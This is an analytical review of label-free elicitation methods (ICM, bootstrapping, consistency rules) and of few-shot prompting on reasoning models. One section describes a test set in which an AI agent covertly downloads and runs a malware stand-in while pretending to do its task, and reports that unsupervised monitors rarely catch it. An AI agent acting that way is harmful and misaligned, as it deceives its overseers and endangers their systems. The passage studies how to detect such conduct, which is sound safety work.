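Wen and colleagues randomly flipped gold labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's imperfect ones. As demonstrations, ICM's labels still did substantially better on every task. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. A random flip can mark an obviously correct sum as false, which makes the rule behind the labels harder to recognise. ICM's mistakes are more likely to be on claims the model would have got wrong anyway.

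In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical account of why such a search can work without labels. They argue that the supervision is already present in the model's original training. They define coherence as the joint probability of a set of answers, which is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. They prove that when the model's probabilities are close to those with which the real answers arise, preferring coherent answers gives the best guaranteed accuracy within a certain family of methods that also use some labels.

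ICM's score is related to this but not the same, because it predicts every label from all the others. Qiu and colleagues mention a long-standing worry in philosophy that beliefs which support one another in both directions can be circular. The following numbers show how this could affect ICM. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the labels of two related claims:

| Labels | Joint probability |
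|---|---|
| Both true | 86% |
| Both false | 10% |
| One true, one false | 2% for each order |

The joint probability of "both true" is 8.6 times that of "both false". Mutual predictability measures how well each label predicts the other. If either claim is true, the other is true with probability 86/88, or 98%. If either is false, the other is false with probability 10/12, or 83%. Multiplying the two probabilities for each pair of labels gives 0.96 for "both true" and 0.69 for "both false", a ratio of only 1.4. A set of labels with low joint probability can therefore score almost as well as one with high joint probability, as long as its labels agree with each other.

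### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM should fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentions the word "sun", and counted that poem as the better one. They asked Llama 3.1 70B only which poem was better. ICM's accuracy was no better than chance.

Nothing in the unlabelled poems indicates that the labels should depend on the word "sun", although a model would probably learn this simple rule from enough labelled examples. The search starts with random labels and then adds the model's own judgements, so it moves towards the model's usual standard for a good poem. ICM can bring out a concept that the model already connects with the task description, but it can't discover what a particular user happens to want. For a preference like this one, even a few gold labels would provide information that the search can't.

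### The cost of checking every label against the rest

To score a set of $n$ labels, the model must make $n$ predictions, each with all the other labels in the prompt. ICM repeats this every time it considers a change, so the total number of predictions grows with the square of the number of claims. The prompts also get longer as the number of claims grows.

Labelling 128 TruthfulQA claims took an average of 2.5 search steps per claim, or 320 steps in total. The set contains about 64 claims on average while it grows, so the 320 steps require roughly 20,000 predictions, plus those for repairs. In the first version of the paper, Wen and colleagues listed the 2.5 as "forward passes", meaning single runs of the model, which made ICM appear to need far less computation than it does. The current version calls them iterations.

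Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 claims using ICM with Llama 3.1 70B on four high-end data-centre chips (H200s). Bootstrapping with up to 128 demonstrations labelled 1,000 claims in about 40 minutes. Canavan and colleagues later chose bootstrapping over ICM because it was faster and its labels were about as accurate.

### The 2026 attempt to reproduce the results

In January 2026, Shrivastava and colleagues reported running the official ICM code on two of the tasks. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256. On the gender task, it reached about 65%, then fell to about 60%. The original team confirmed that the settings matched those in the paper, and other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems.

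The finished Alpaca labels were 46% accurate, which for 256 labels is within the range expected from guessing. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have given better labels, but finding the peak requires gold labels. Without them, an experimenter can track the score $U(D)$, which measures how well the labels fit together, not whether they are correct. A small gold-labelled sample would help, but the method would then no longer be label-free. With 50 gold labels, each accuracy estimate would have a standard error of about 6 points, making a brief peak hard to locate. Those 50 labels might also be more useful as demonstrations.

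The cause of the collapse is still unclear. Neither the discussion under the report of the failed runs nor Wen's later comments on the forum contain an explanation. To guard against a different error, accidental use of the gold labels, the original team had removed the labels from the data files and run the search again, and one member had replicated the findings with separate code on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

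Other results with ICM are mixed. The most positive come from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, which Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei presented in 2026. They used four open-weight base models to label about 2,000 everyday moral judgements, and for every model, at least 81% of the labels matched people's answers. On a second benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 65% zero-shot to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on questions about which of two situations is more pleasant. These were the benchmark's only questions that asked for a comparison, as Alpaca and the gender task do. *Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*, a small reimplementation by the GitHub user mychiffonn, had the least positive results, with only 56–60% on 100 TruthfulQA claims, but it used different models and left out the repair step.

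Researchers disagree about which part of ICM is responsible for its results. Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability, because the best runs without the consistency rule were often about as good, although more runs collapsed. On Alpaca, however, the search without that rule almost always gave every example the same label. A researcher who mentored the follow-up work became more doubtful that mutual predictability is essential, according to their comment on *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the Anthropic forum post that announced the method. Another commenter, who was replicating the project, found that consistency mattered much more. The follow-up experiments support these doubts, since simpler methods that never calculate mutual predictability came close to ICM's results.

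## Repeated self-labelling on Llama 3.1, and tests that make it fail

The simpler methods come from Shrivastava and colleagues, who identified five components of ICM and tested which ones mattered. ICM's search starts from a few randomly labelled claims, uses earlier labels as demonstrations for later ones, tends to label easy claims before hard ones, removes contradictions, and favours labels that predict one another. The simpler methods use the first four components, omit the fifth, and need little compute. Using earlier labels as demonstrations (bootstrapping) and removing contradictions helped most, and together they came close to matching gold labels. *Zero-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) had already proposed labelling in rounds without gold labels, partly because random labels had worked well in earlier experiments.

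The team used the same tasks as Wen and colleagues and the same base models: Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K verification, and Llama 3.1 70B for Alpaca, TruthfulQA and the gender task. Guessing scores about 50% on each task.

### How far random labels go

The team first tried prompts in which half the demonstrations, chosen at random, were labelled "True" and the rest "False". On Alpaca, one randomly labelled demonstration clearly beat zero-shot prompting and came within a point of prompts with gold labels. Alpaca is therefore a poor test of label-free prompting, since almost any labels work.

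GSM8K verification is more informative. Four randomly labelled demonstrations raised accuracy by about 10 points, from roughly 51% to 61%, and adding more didn't help. With gold labels, accuracy kept rising to about 68% at 16 demonstrations. The gap recovered by random labels is therefore

$$\frac{61 - 51}{68 - 51} = \frac{10}{17} \approx 59\%$$

This figure depends heavily on the zero-shot score. Wen and colleagues had measured 48% zero-shot, and with that as the baseline, the same 61% would close 65% of the gap.

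Four random labels added about 13 points on TruthfulQA but made accuracy clearly worse than zero-shot on the gender task. This is probably because the model already got about 75% of the gender task right without demonstrations. It had little to learn about the format or the task, and labels that are wrong half the time could only mislead it.

The team's summary gives the gap recovered as a range across datasets:

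| Labels | In prompts | In fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random, in the demonstrations | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapped, with contradictions removed | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The fine-tuning figures in the first row come from training on the answers the model gave after seeing random labels, not on the random labels themselves. The ranges can't include the gender task because random labels would have a negative score there.

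More than half of the gap therefore closes without any informative labels. If a label-free method recovers 80% of the gap, most of that gain may come from showing the model what the task looks like, so random labels are a better baseline for the method than zero-shot prompting.

### Bootstrapping, round by round

In the version behind the prompting results, bootstrapping works like this:

1. The model labels a random batch of training claims zero-shot.
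2. The experimenter takes a new batch. Ahead of each claim go eight claims from the first batch with the labels the model gave them, four "True" and four "False". The model labels the new batch with these prompts.
3. The experimenter draws 128 claims from the second batch, again half "True" and half "False", and puts them ahead of each test question.

On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to the level with gold labels. On GSM8K, the first round did little, and the model needed at least two rounds. This makes sense given the zero-shot score. If the model's first answers are about 51% accurate, eight of them in a prompt should help about as much as eight random labels. But the model's answers with that prompt are about 61% accurate. A new prompt with 128 of these has roughly 78 right labels and 50 wrong ones, which is enough to point towards the correct rule.

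Starting from answers given after random demonstrations, instead of zero-shot answers, made little difference to the final result. Running more rounds, or using more demonstrations in the last round, added at most one or two points.

Choosing the most confident answers also helped less than expected from the GPT-4o experiments. From each batch of 512, the team kept the 64 "True" and 64 "False" answers with the highest confidence. This improved results on TruthfulQA after one round, but after two rounds it was not much better than choosing answers at random. On GSM8K and Alpaca, the most confident quarter of the zero-shot answers was only slightly more accurate than the rest, so filtering by confidence could not help much. Gu and colleagues' filter made a much bigger difference, but their models started with up to 16 gold examples and could mostly do the task already.

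Qiu and colleagues ran many more rounds on a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, which had to solve GSM8K problems rather than just judge solutions. In each of 40 rounds, the model kept some of its answers to 100 questions as demonstrations and redid the others. Average accuracy on the 100 questions rose from 24.9% to 35.6% in the best setting, where the model redid about three quarters of its answers. Some runs collapsed when every new answer depended on the current demonstrations, so the team generated half of the new answers with the original prompt instead.

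They also report an average peak of 45.9%, at around round 20, and conclude that most of the gain comes in the first 20 rounds. Their numbers don't support that conclusion well. The 45.9% is the average accuracy of each run's best round, which nobody could identify without gold labels. The average peak round has a standard error of 1.6 over 100 runs, so the standard deviation is about 16 rounds. With that much spread in a 40-round experiment, many runs must have peaked near the start and many near the end. The improvement is real, since accuracy on 200 questions outside the set rose from about 30% to 40%.

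### Removing contradictions

The other useful part of ICM was logical consistency. On Alpaca and the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues had the model score the two opposing claims about each pair, then marked the higher-scoring claim "True" and the other "False".

On GSM8K, there are several proposed solutions to each problem. The model gives each solution a truth score, which is positive if "True" is the more probable label and negative if "False" is. The experimenter finds the solution with the highest score, marks it and every solution with the same final answer "True", and marks the others "False". If no score is above zero, all of them are "False". For a problem with four solutions, this could look as follows:

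| Final answer | Truth score | Label from the score alone | Label after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.9 | True | True |
| 24 | −0.2 | False | True |
| 10 | 0.4 | True | False |
| 64 | −1.1 | False | False |

The rule changes two of the four labels. Both changes are corrections if 24 is correct, but if it isn't, the rule has given a wrong answer a second "True" label. So the rule helps when the model's most confident judgement on a problem is more reliable than its average one.

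Fine-tuning on zero-shot answers cleaned up in this way almost matched fine-tuning on gold labels for GSM8K and Alpaca. In prompting, the team also applied the rule to the model's final answers at test time, which improved accuracy. They left this out of the main comparison because a user may not have several candidate answers to compare.

On TruthfulQA, the rule leaks the gold labels, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiments. The answer key sorts each question's answers into two groups, and the model only has to decide which group is true. If it confidently identifies one correct answer, it labels all the question's other answers correctly too.

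The leak affects any TruthfulQA result that relies on this rule, whether from ICM or consistent bootstrapping. It doesn't affect plain bootstrapping, or any results on GSM8K and Alpaca, where the experimenter can spot contradictions without knowing the answers. Even with the leak, fine-tuning on consistent zero-shot answers did not match fine-tuning on gold labels on TruthfulQA.

### From 2,000 training examples to 30,000

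Wen and colleagues trained on about 2,000 examples per task. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many gold-labelled examples, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with about 30,000. Training on gold labels then gained about 10 points. Most of the label-free methods gained nothing, and some collapsed to 50–55% within one or two passes through the data. ICM might do better, but they didn't test it at this size.

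The collapse probably comes from early mistakes feeding back into later labels. The model labels 512 examples, trains on them, and then labels the next 512 with its updated parameters. This happens about four times per pass with 2,000 examples and almost 60 times with 30,000, so an early mistake has many more chances to spread.

The same pattern occurs in reinforcement learning when a model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, if the most common answer is wrong, training makes it more common still and the next vote more lopsided. Wrong majorities were much more frequent on hard questions. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the accuracy of the model's labels fell steadily before its performance collapsed, and leaving the wrong labels out of training prevented the collapse. That fix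 needs gold labels, but it shows that the wrong labels caused the collapse.

One fix that needs no gold labels is to generate all the labels once, before training starts. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), labels fixed in advance by majority vote kept training stable and worked about as well as labels updated during training. Fixed labels also stopped the collapse in Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments. But when the labels came from consistent zero-shot answers on the small training sets, fixed labels did much worse than updated ones. When they came from bootstrapped answers, 30,000 fixed labels were no better than 2,000.

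### Eliciting an ability or teaching one

Shrivastava and colleagues think the model learned something new from the larger training set, whereas the smaller one mostly brought out what it already knew. The model's own labels could also bring out existing knowledge, but they couldn't add to it.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to measure this distinction. They add up how much worse the model was at predicting each training label, just before training on it, than the finished model is at predicting new ones:

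$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on the $i$-th training example at that moment, and $L$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. In bits, the loss is 1 for a 50/50 guess between "True" and "False" and 0 for a correct answer given with certainty.

Suppose a model starts by guessing, at 1 bit per label, and ends at 0.5. If it gets there after ten examples and stays there, the excess sums to 10 × 0.5 = 5 bits. If it improves steadily over 10,000 examples, the average excess is 0.25 bits and the sum is 2,500. The final accuracy can be the same, but in the first case the examples only had to show the model which of its abilities to use. *Bits That Count* applies this measure to several model families and finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. A single training example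 was often enough to bring out a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that small changes to the model can also be enough for large gains. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a model without fine-tuning and a fully fine-tuned one.

The prompting curves look like elicitation in this sense, since Alpaca needed only one demonstration and GSM8K verification needed about 16. A gain that appears only with tens of thousands of gold labels looks more like teaching. It makes sense that self-generated labels can't provide that gain, because a model already predicts most of its own labels well and has little to learn from them.

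But Shrivastava and colleagues didn't measure EDL, and other explanations are possible. On Alpaca, the extra labels may teach the model the annotators' tastes more than any skill. The label-free methods may also have failed because their labels contained systematic errors. Training on 30,000 gold labels, with enough flipped at random to match the accuracy of the model's own labels, would help test the second explanation. If accuracy still rose with the size of the training set, the pattern of the errors would be the problem.

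### The answer a professor gave

Shrivastava and colleagues described their tests as idealised. True and false claims were about equally common, every claim had a definite answer, and nothing else in the text stood out more than whether the claim was true. The following month, Canavan and colleagues, mostly the same people, published tests that remove each of these conditions. They compared bootstrapped prompting with zero-shot, random-label and gold-label prompts. They also tested probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity. Some used no labels, and others learned from labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers.

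The first test added a hint to GSM8K problems. In simplified wording, a prompt for Llama 3.1 8B looked like this:

```
Question: A pack holds 6 eggs. How many eggs are in 4 packs?
A professor told me it's 10, but I'm not sure.

Response 1: 6 × 4 = 24
Response 2: 6 + 4 = 10

Claim: Response 1 is better than Response 2.
This claim is
```

The researchers chose at random which answer the professor supported, so a model that always follows the professor scores 50%. The hint lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Less interesting changes had smaller effects. Adding extra exclamation marks and question marks to one of the responses usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and putting one response into the past or future tense usually lowered it by less than 2.

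Canavan and colleagues conclude that the methods pick up whatever stands out most to the model. To a model trained on human writing, a professor's opinion presumably stands out more than the tense of a verb. The opinion would also be useful evidence in ordinary text, since professors are more often right than wrong. In this dataset it carries no information, but the unlabelled prompts don't indicate that.

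### Truth and politics

The second dataset, LIAR, consists of statements collected by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The researchers used labels for whether each statement was factually correct and whether it was left-wing, and the two were uncorrelated. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B about political leaning, every method's labels matched political leaning better than factual correctness. When they asked about factual correctness, the labels from nearly every method, including bootstrapped prompting, still matched political leaning better. The only exceptions were certain combinations of many probes.

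So a user could ask which statements are true and get "true" and "false" labels that actually mark which statements are left-wing.

This may be partly because the model lacks the relevant knowledge. It is hard to tell whether a politician's remark about last year's budget was accurate from the remark alone, and the model had to answer at once, without a chain of thought. The remark's political leaning is usually obvious from the wording, so a model that can't judge accuracy can still label remarks by their leaning. A larger model with more knowledge might do better.

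The third dataset fits this explanation. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, and the researchers asked either whether a comment was toxic or whether it was sexually explicit. Toxicity was the more noticeable feature. When they asked about sexual explicitness, the labels from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. Here the model can answer either question just by reading the comment, and the wording of the prompt was evidently enough to keep the bootstrapped labels on the question asked.

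### Looking for rare attacks

In safety work, the interesting cases are often rare. Canavan and colleagues tested this situation with sequences of ten commands that an AI agent had issued to a computer. In the malicious sequences, the agent downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware while pretending to do its task. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of the training set.

Each method's score is how often it rates a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. When 99% or 100% of the sequences in the unlabelled training set were safe, no method that relied on that set scored above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 with the 8B model. It wasn't trained on the commands, so their imbalance couldn't affect it.

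Results were already poor when the training set was balanced. A summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), attributes this partly to conspicuous but irrelevant features such as length.

Bootstrapping draws equal numbers of "True" and "False" labels to protect against one-sided prompts, but this works badly when one class is rare. In a batch of 512 sequences of which 1% are malicious, only about five should be labelled "suspicious". A prompt with 64 "suspicious" demonstrations from that batch must therefore contain at least 59 wrong ones. Without balancing, almost every label in the prompt would be "safe". A user could aim for the right proportions, but would have to know roughly how common attacks are.

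### Confidence on questions without a factual answer

The last test mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as a claim that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. Ideally, Llama 3.1 70B would give very high or very low truth scores to the mathematics and middling ones to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this as the share of the total spread in scores that comes from within the mathematics:

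$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

$G$ stands for the GSM8K scores and $X$ for an equal mixture of GSM8K and political scores. If the GSM8K scores are all +4 or −4 and the political scores are all +1 or −1, in equal numbers, the result is 8/8.5, or 94%. If the political scores are also +4 or −4, it is 50%.

None of the label-free or easy-to-hard methods reached 60%. If both kinds of scores have the same average, 60% means the political scores are still about 80% as spread out as the mathematical ones.

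Bootstrapped prompting was good at telling right from wrong solutions in mathematics, but on the political questions, which had no correct answers, it marked all the liberal answers as correct. Some of the probes did badly on both subjects because they learned to separate mathematics from politics rather than true from false.

The format may encourage the overconfidence. Every demonstration in a bootstrapped prompt is labelled either "True" or "False", including those about gun rights, so the model sees many political opinions with definite verdicts. In the gold-label prompts used for comparison, the opinions were labelled "indeterminate". Adding a third label to bootstrapping might help, but the model would have to start using it without any examples of when it applies.

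### How consistent labels can answer the wrong question

The LIAR result shows most clearly why the usual internal checks don't catch these failures. Suppose a dataset contains four kinds of statements in equal numbers:

| Statement | Labels by truth | Labels by politics |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing and correct | True | True |
| Left-wing and incorrect | False | True |
| Right-wing and correct | True | False |
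| Right-wing and incorrect | False | False |

The two sets of labels differ on incorrect left-wing statements, which are "False" by truth and "True" by politics, and on correct right-wing ones, where the labels are reversed. Each set follows one rule that the model has learned well, contains equal numbers of both labels, and gives opposite labels to a statement and its denial whenever the denial comes from the other political side. Half of the political labels are factually correct, but each is easy to predict from the others.

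Bootstrapping can turn a slight lean towards the wrong rule into a strong one. Suppose the model is asked whether statements are true, but its first labels fit a political rule on 60% of them and the factual rule on 55%. In a prompt with 128 of these labels, about 77 fit the political rule and 70 fit the factual one. The political rule is also easier to infer from the text, so the next labels may fit it on 75% of statements. The labels are then more consistent and the model is more confident, but it has moved further from judging whether the statements are true.

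*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that arbitrary features, not just knowledge, can meet the consistency conditions of Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that looks for a direction separating contradictory statements. In the paper's experiments, such methods found whichever feature was most prominent.

In reply to the worry about coherent falsehoods, Qiu and colleagues argue that the search starts from the great deal the model has learned from its training text. A set of answers that contradicts that knowledge, such as a conspiracy theory, should have a low joint probability. They have some evidence for this. They asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to advanced mathematics problems and for wrong but convincing ones, and scored both with a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The model gave the deceptive solutions higher probability individually, but the honest ones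 raised each other's probability more when it read several on related topics together.

Those deceptive solutions were invented separately and share no common rule, whereas political labels follow one that appears throughout the training text. Political labels are also correct answers to a different question, so they needn't contradict anything the model has learned. Qiu and colleagues' reply works better against falsehoods than against labels that answer the wrong question, and they leave open whether the model's knowledge is enough to determine a single best set of answers.

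A few gold labels would usually expose the problem. Labels that follow politics alone have a 0.6% chance of matching the gold labels on 16 or more of 20 statements. Canavan and colleagues are more worried about uses where nobody can supply even 20 gold labels, such as detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. In those uses, the labels could be wrong for a long time before anyone found out.

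## Models trained to reason: when examples stop helping

The Llama models in Canavan and colleagues' tests had to label each claim immediately. Most current models reason before they answer, so a worked example may teach them little and may even lead them away from a method that already works.

### Medprompt on GPT-4, then examples on o1

Microsoft's Medprompt, a prompting method for medical exam questions, dates from when examples still clearly helped. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) describes how GPT-4 first answered a set of training questions and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers discarded every solution whose answer didn't match the gold label, the same check that Reinforced ICL uses. For each test question, they put the five most similar solved questions before it in the prompt. GPT-4 answered five times, with the options in a different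 order each time, and the researchers took the most common answer.

On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 90.2% with Medprompt and 81.4% with five ordinary examples. In a simpler test with five fixed examples and no voting, it scored 86.9% when the examples contained its own reasoning and 83.8% when they contained reasoning by clinical experts. GPT-4's reasoning was longer and more detailed, which may be why it worked better. Expanding Medprompt from five examples and five votes to 20 examples and 11 votes added only 0.4 points, or about five questions.

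A year later, in *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) tried the same techniques on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It scored 96.0% on MedQA with no examples, and adding five examples lowered its accuracy significantly. On the other medical tests, examples generally made no difference or lowered accuracy, while majority voting helped on every test. Nori and colleagues suggest that several similar examples may have confused the model, but they couldn't check because OpenAI hides o1's reasoning. Examples had little room to improve on 96%, particularly as some MedQA questions have wrong labels, but that doesn't explain why they lowered the score.

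### Three small models on school mathematics

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, ran a more detailed comparison on GSM8K with three models from 2024. Mathstral-7B is a Mistral model with extra training in multi-step mathematics, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are general-purpose. All three can write step-by-step solutions without being shown an example, though none is a reasoning model like o1.

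The prompts contained one to 16 examples picked at random from the training set. In one version, the examples used the dataset's own short solutions. In another, they used solutions the model had written itself, and the team kept only those with correct final answers. Each score is an average over ten random draws.

Mathstral scored 83.8% when the prompt contained only the problem, but at most 74.2% when it also contained examples with the dataset's solutions. With Mathstral's own solutions in the examples, it scored 83.6%. Both kinds of examples used problems from the same training set, so most of the loss must have come from the way the dataset's solutions were written. Pushkin and colleagues think that imitating an unfamiliar style interferes with the model's ability to solve the problem.

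Dataset examples hurt Qwen's performance less than the paper's text suggests. The text gives 83.4% as Qwen's best score with dataset examples, but the results include 87.6% with four examples, one point below the 88.6% without any.

The best self-written examples came from solutions that began with "Let's think step by step". The top row below gives the accuracy with that phrase and no examples.

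| Own examples | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| 1 | 84.8% | 91.1% | 81.1% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 91.4% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 85.5% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| 8 | 85.5% | 91.5% | 82.0% |
| 16 | 85.2% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

Pushkin and colleagues found that Mathstral scored slightly lower with its own examples than with zero-shot prompting. The gap was 0.6 points in the table, or about eight of 1,319 questions, and 0.2 points without the step-by-step phrase. So the examples didn't help Mathstral, but there is little evidence that they hurt it. They stress this result and describe Mathstral as the most advanced reasoning model they tested, which is true of its specialised training, although Qwen scored higher. Choosing examples without labels would probably do no better, because it would let wrong solutions into the prompt.

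Llama, the model with the least training in mathematics, gained 3 points from 16 examples. When its examples came from solutions written without the step-by-step phrase, accuracy rose from 67.3% with no examples to 77.7% with four, then fell to 72.8% with 16. Some of those solutions continued into unrelated conversation after the answer. Removing that text and dropping incomplete solutions raised the 16-example score by 2.2 points, so these flaws explain part of the decline.

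### How a format gain can look like a reasoning gain

To grade thousands of solutions, researchers use a script that picks out the final answer. Suppose the script takes the last number in the reply, and the question is how many books fit on 3 shelves that hold 8 each:

| Prompt | Reply | Number the script takes |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3 × 8 = 24, so the answer is [24]. That is the total for all 3 shelves. | 3 |
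| Four examples | 3 × 8 = 24. So the answer is 24. | 24 |

Both replies are right, but the script marks the first one wrong. Suppose the model solves 80 of 100 problems with or without examples, but without them it ends 30 of the 80 correct replies with a remark like the one in the first reply. It then scores 50% without examples and 80% with them. The 30-point gain looks like better mathematical ability, but it occurs only because the examples stop the model from adding the remark.

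Pushkin and colleagues measured an even larger effect of this kind. GSM8K's own solutions end with four hash signs and the answer, so their strict script looked for that pattern. For comparison, they asked the model to restate its final answer as a single number. Here are both scores for the same solutions by Qwen:

| Dataset examples | Strict script | Restated answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 86.9% |
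| 2 | 14.7% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 84.5% |

Qwen solved slightly fewer problems with 16 examples than with one. Its score under the strict script still rose from very low to good, because with one example, 96.5% of its replies had no answer in the required form.

An instruction about the format worked just as well. With the instruction and a single example, Qwen scored 83.3% on the strict script. But its accuracy on restated answers was 83.4%, 3.5 points lower than without the instruction, so keeping to the format may have led it to solve fewer problems correctly.

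Scoring scripts can also make examples look harmful. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B sort 200 news articles by topic. When the prompt included five examples, their first script couldn't read 76% of the replies, and the model scored 0.26 out of 1. With a better script, it scored 0.79, still below the 0.91 it scored without examples. They blame wordy replies, but the first script as printed would have found a topic name inside a sentence, so the cause of the failures is unclear.

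The remaining drop may be real. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) tested 12 models on two classification tasks, and only Llama 3.3 70B did worse with examples on both. On average across models, examples still improved classification, by 23.9 points on news and 3.4 on legal text.

### What remains after fixing the script

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found the last-number problem in widely used evaluation software. They prompted the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box. In one reply, the box contained the correct answer, 6, but the script took 12. After they corrected the script to read the box, zero-shot accuracy on GSM8K rose above every score with examples. That comparison was uneven because they corrected only the zero-shot scores, but they used the corrected script for all prompts in the later tests.

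Before the correction, they also tested which part of an example was helping. They replaced the question with "xxx", then the reasoning too. Scores fell at each step, but the examples still helped when the only meaningful text left was the closing phrase that gives the answer. When they replaced that phrase too, accuracy returned to the zero-shot level. We would expect this if the examples mainly show the model how to end its reply.

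Using the corrected script, Cheng and colleagues varied the number of examples, up to eight, and how they were chosen. For Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters, the zero-shot prompt usually worked best. In the few exceptions on GSM8K, examples added about 0.2 points, or three questions. On the harder MATH benchmark, nearly every prompt with examples did worse than zero-shot.

Examples improved the reasoning of some weaker models, including Llama 3.2 1B and two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is newer but much smaller than those two, did best without examples. Whether examples help therefore seems to depend more on a model's training than on its size.

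Perhaps the examples were too easy for the stronger models. Cheng and colleagues tried solutions written by two more capable models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, and these generally worked better than the usual eight examples. Qwen2.5-72B beat its zero-shot score on MATH when given six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max, but in most cases the gain over zero-shot was small or absent.

They conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples, partly because replacing half the words with "XXX" or shuffling them did little harm. But their error counts show that the examples did change the model's answers. Llama 3.1 8B got almost the same score on GSM8K with eight examples as with none, but it missed 91 questions in both cases, 92 only without examples, and 91 only with them. Almost any change to a prompt can change the answer to a borderline question, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the model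 learned anything from the examples.

Copying the format of examples can also make a model less accurate. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, three examples that gave only answers made models worse at mathematics and science, probably because they stopped writing out their reasoning. Three examples helped with question answering and summaries. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) reports that 16 examples taught a small model to answer with a single lower-case word. When all 16 had the same sentence pattern and the test questions had other patterns, accuracy fell from 7.4% to 3.8%, because the model applied the shortcut for the examples' pattern to every question.

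### Reasoning models with 16 to 128 solutions

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* found more benefit from examples, using longer prompts and true reasoning models. In mathematics, adding worked solutions helped QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and two sizes of Qwen3, but not the ordinary instruction-trained models.

The study also compared the dataset's solutions with the first solution that each Qwen3 model wrote for the same problem, right or wrong. Nobody filtered these with an answer key, so this is a label-free test on reasoning models. On number theory problems from MATH, average accuracy over five random orders was:

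| Solutions in the prompt | Qwen3-8B, dataset | Qwen3-8B, own | Qwen3-14B, dataset | Qwen3-14B, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83.5% | 83.6% | 86.3% | 89.3% |
| 32 | 85.2% | 87.4% | 88.1% | 92.2% |
| 64 | 88.0% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 93.3% |
| 128 | 86.9% | 88.5% | 91.2% | 94.4% |

The 14B model was still improving when given 128 of its own solutions as examples, while the 8B model peaked at 64. The 14B model also gained more from writing its own examples, although the study generally found that this advantage shrinks as models get stronger. With 16 or 32 examples, the 8B model did better using the 14B model's solutions than its own, but with 128 it scored 81.2% using the 14B model's solutions and 88.5% using its own.

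These results don't contradict the two studies that found zero-shot best, because *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* starts at 16 solutions and gives no zero-shot scores. If 16 solutions lower a model's accuracy below its zero-shot level, part of the rise up to 128 only makes up for that loss. A single zero-shot run per model would show whether this happens.

The gains also depended on the task. Qwen3-14B stayed at about 66% on geometry from 16 to 64 dataset solutions, then rose to 73% at 128. On DetectiveQA, a set of questions about detective novels, Qwen3-14B fell from 76% to 73%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stayed at about 76% on geometry but rose from 81% to 86% on DetectiveQA. The DetectiveQA scores are consistent with a test of 154 questions, so GPT-5.2's gain would be only eight more correct answers.

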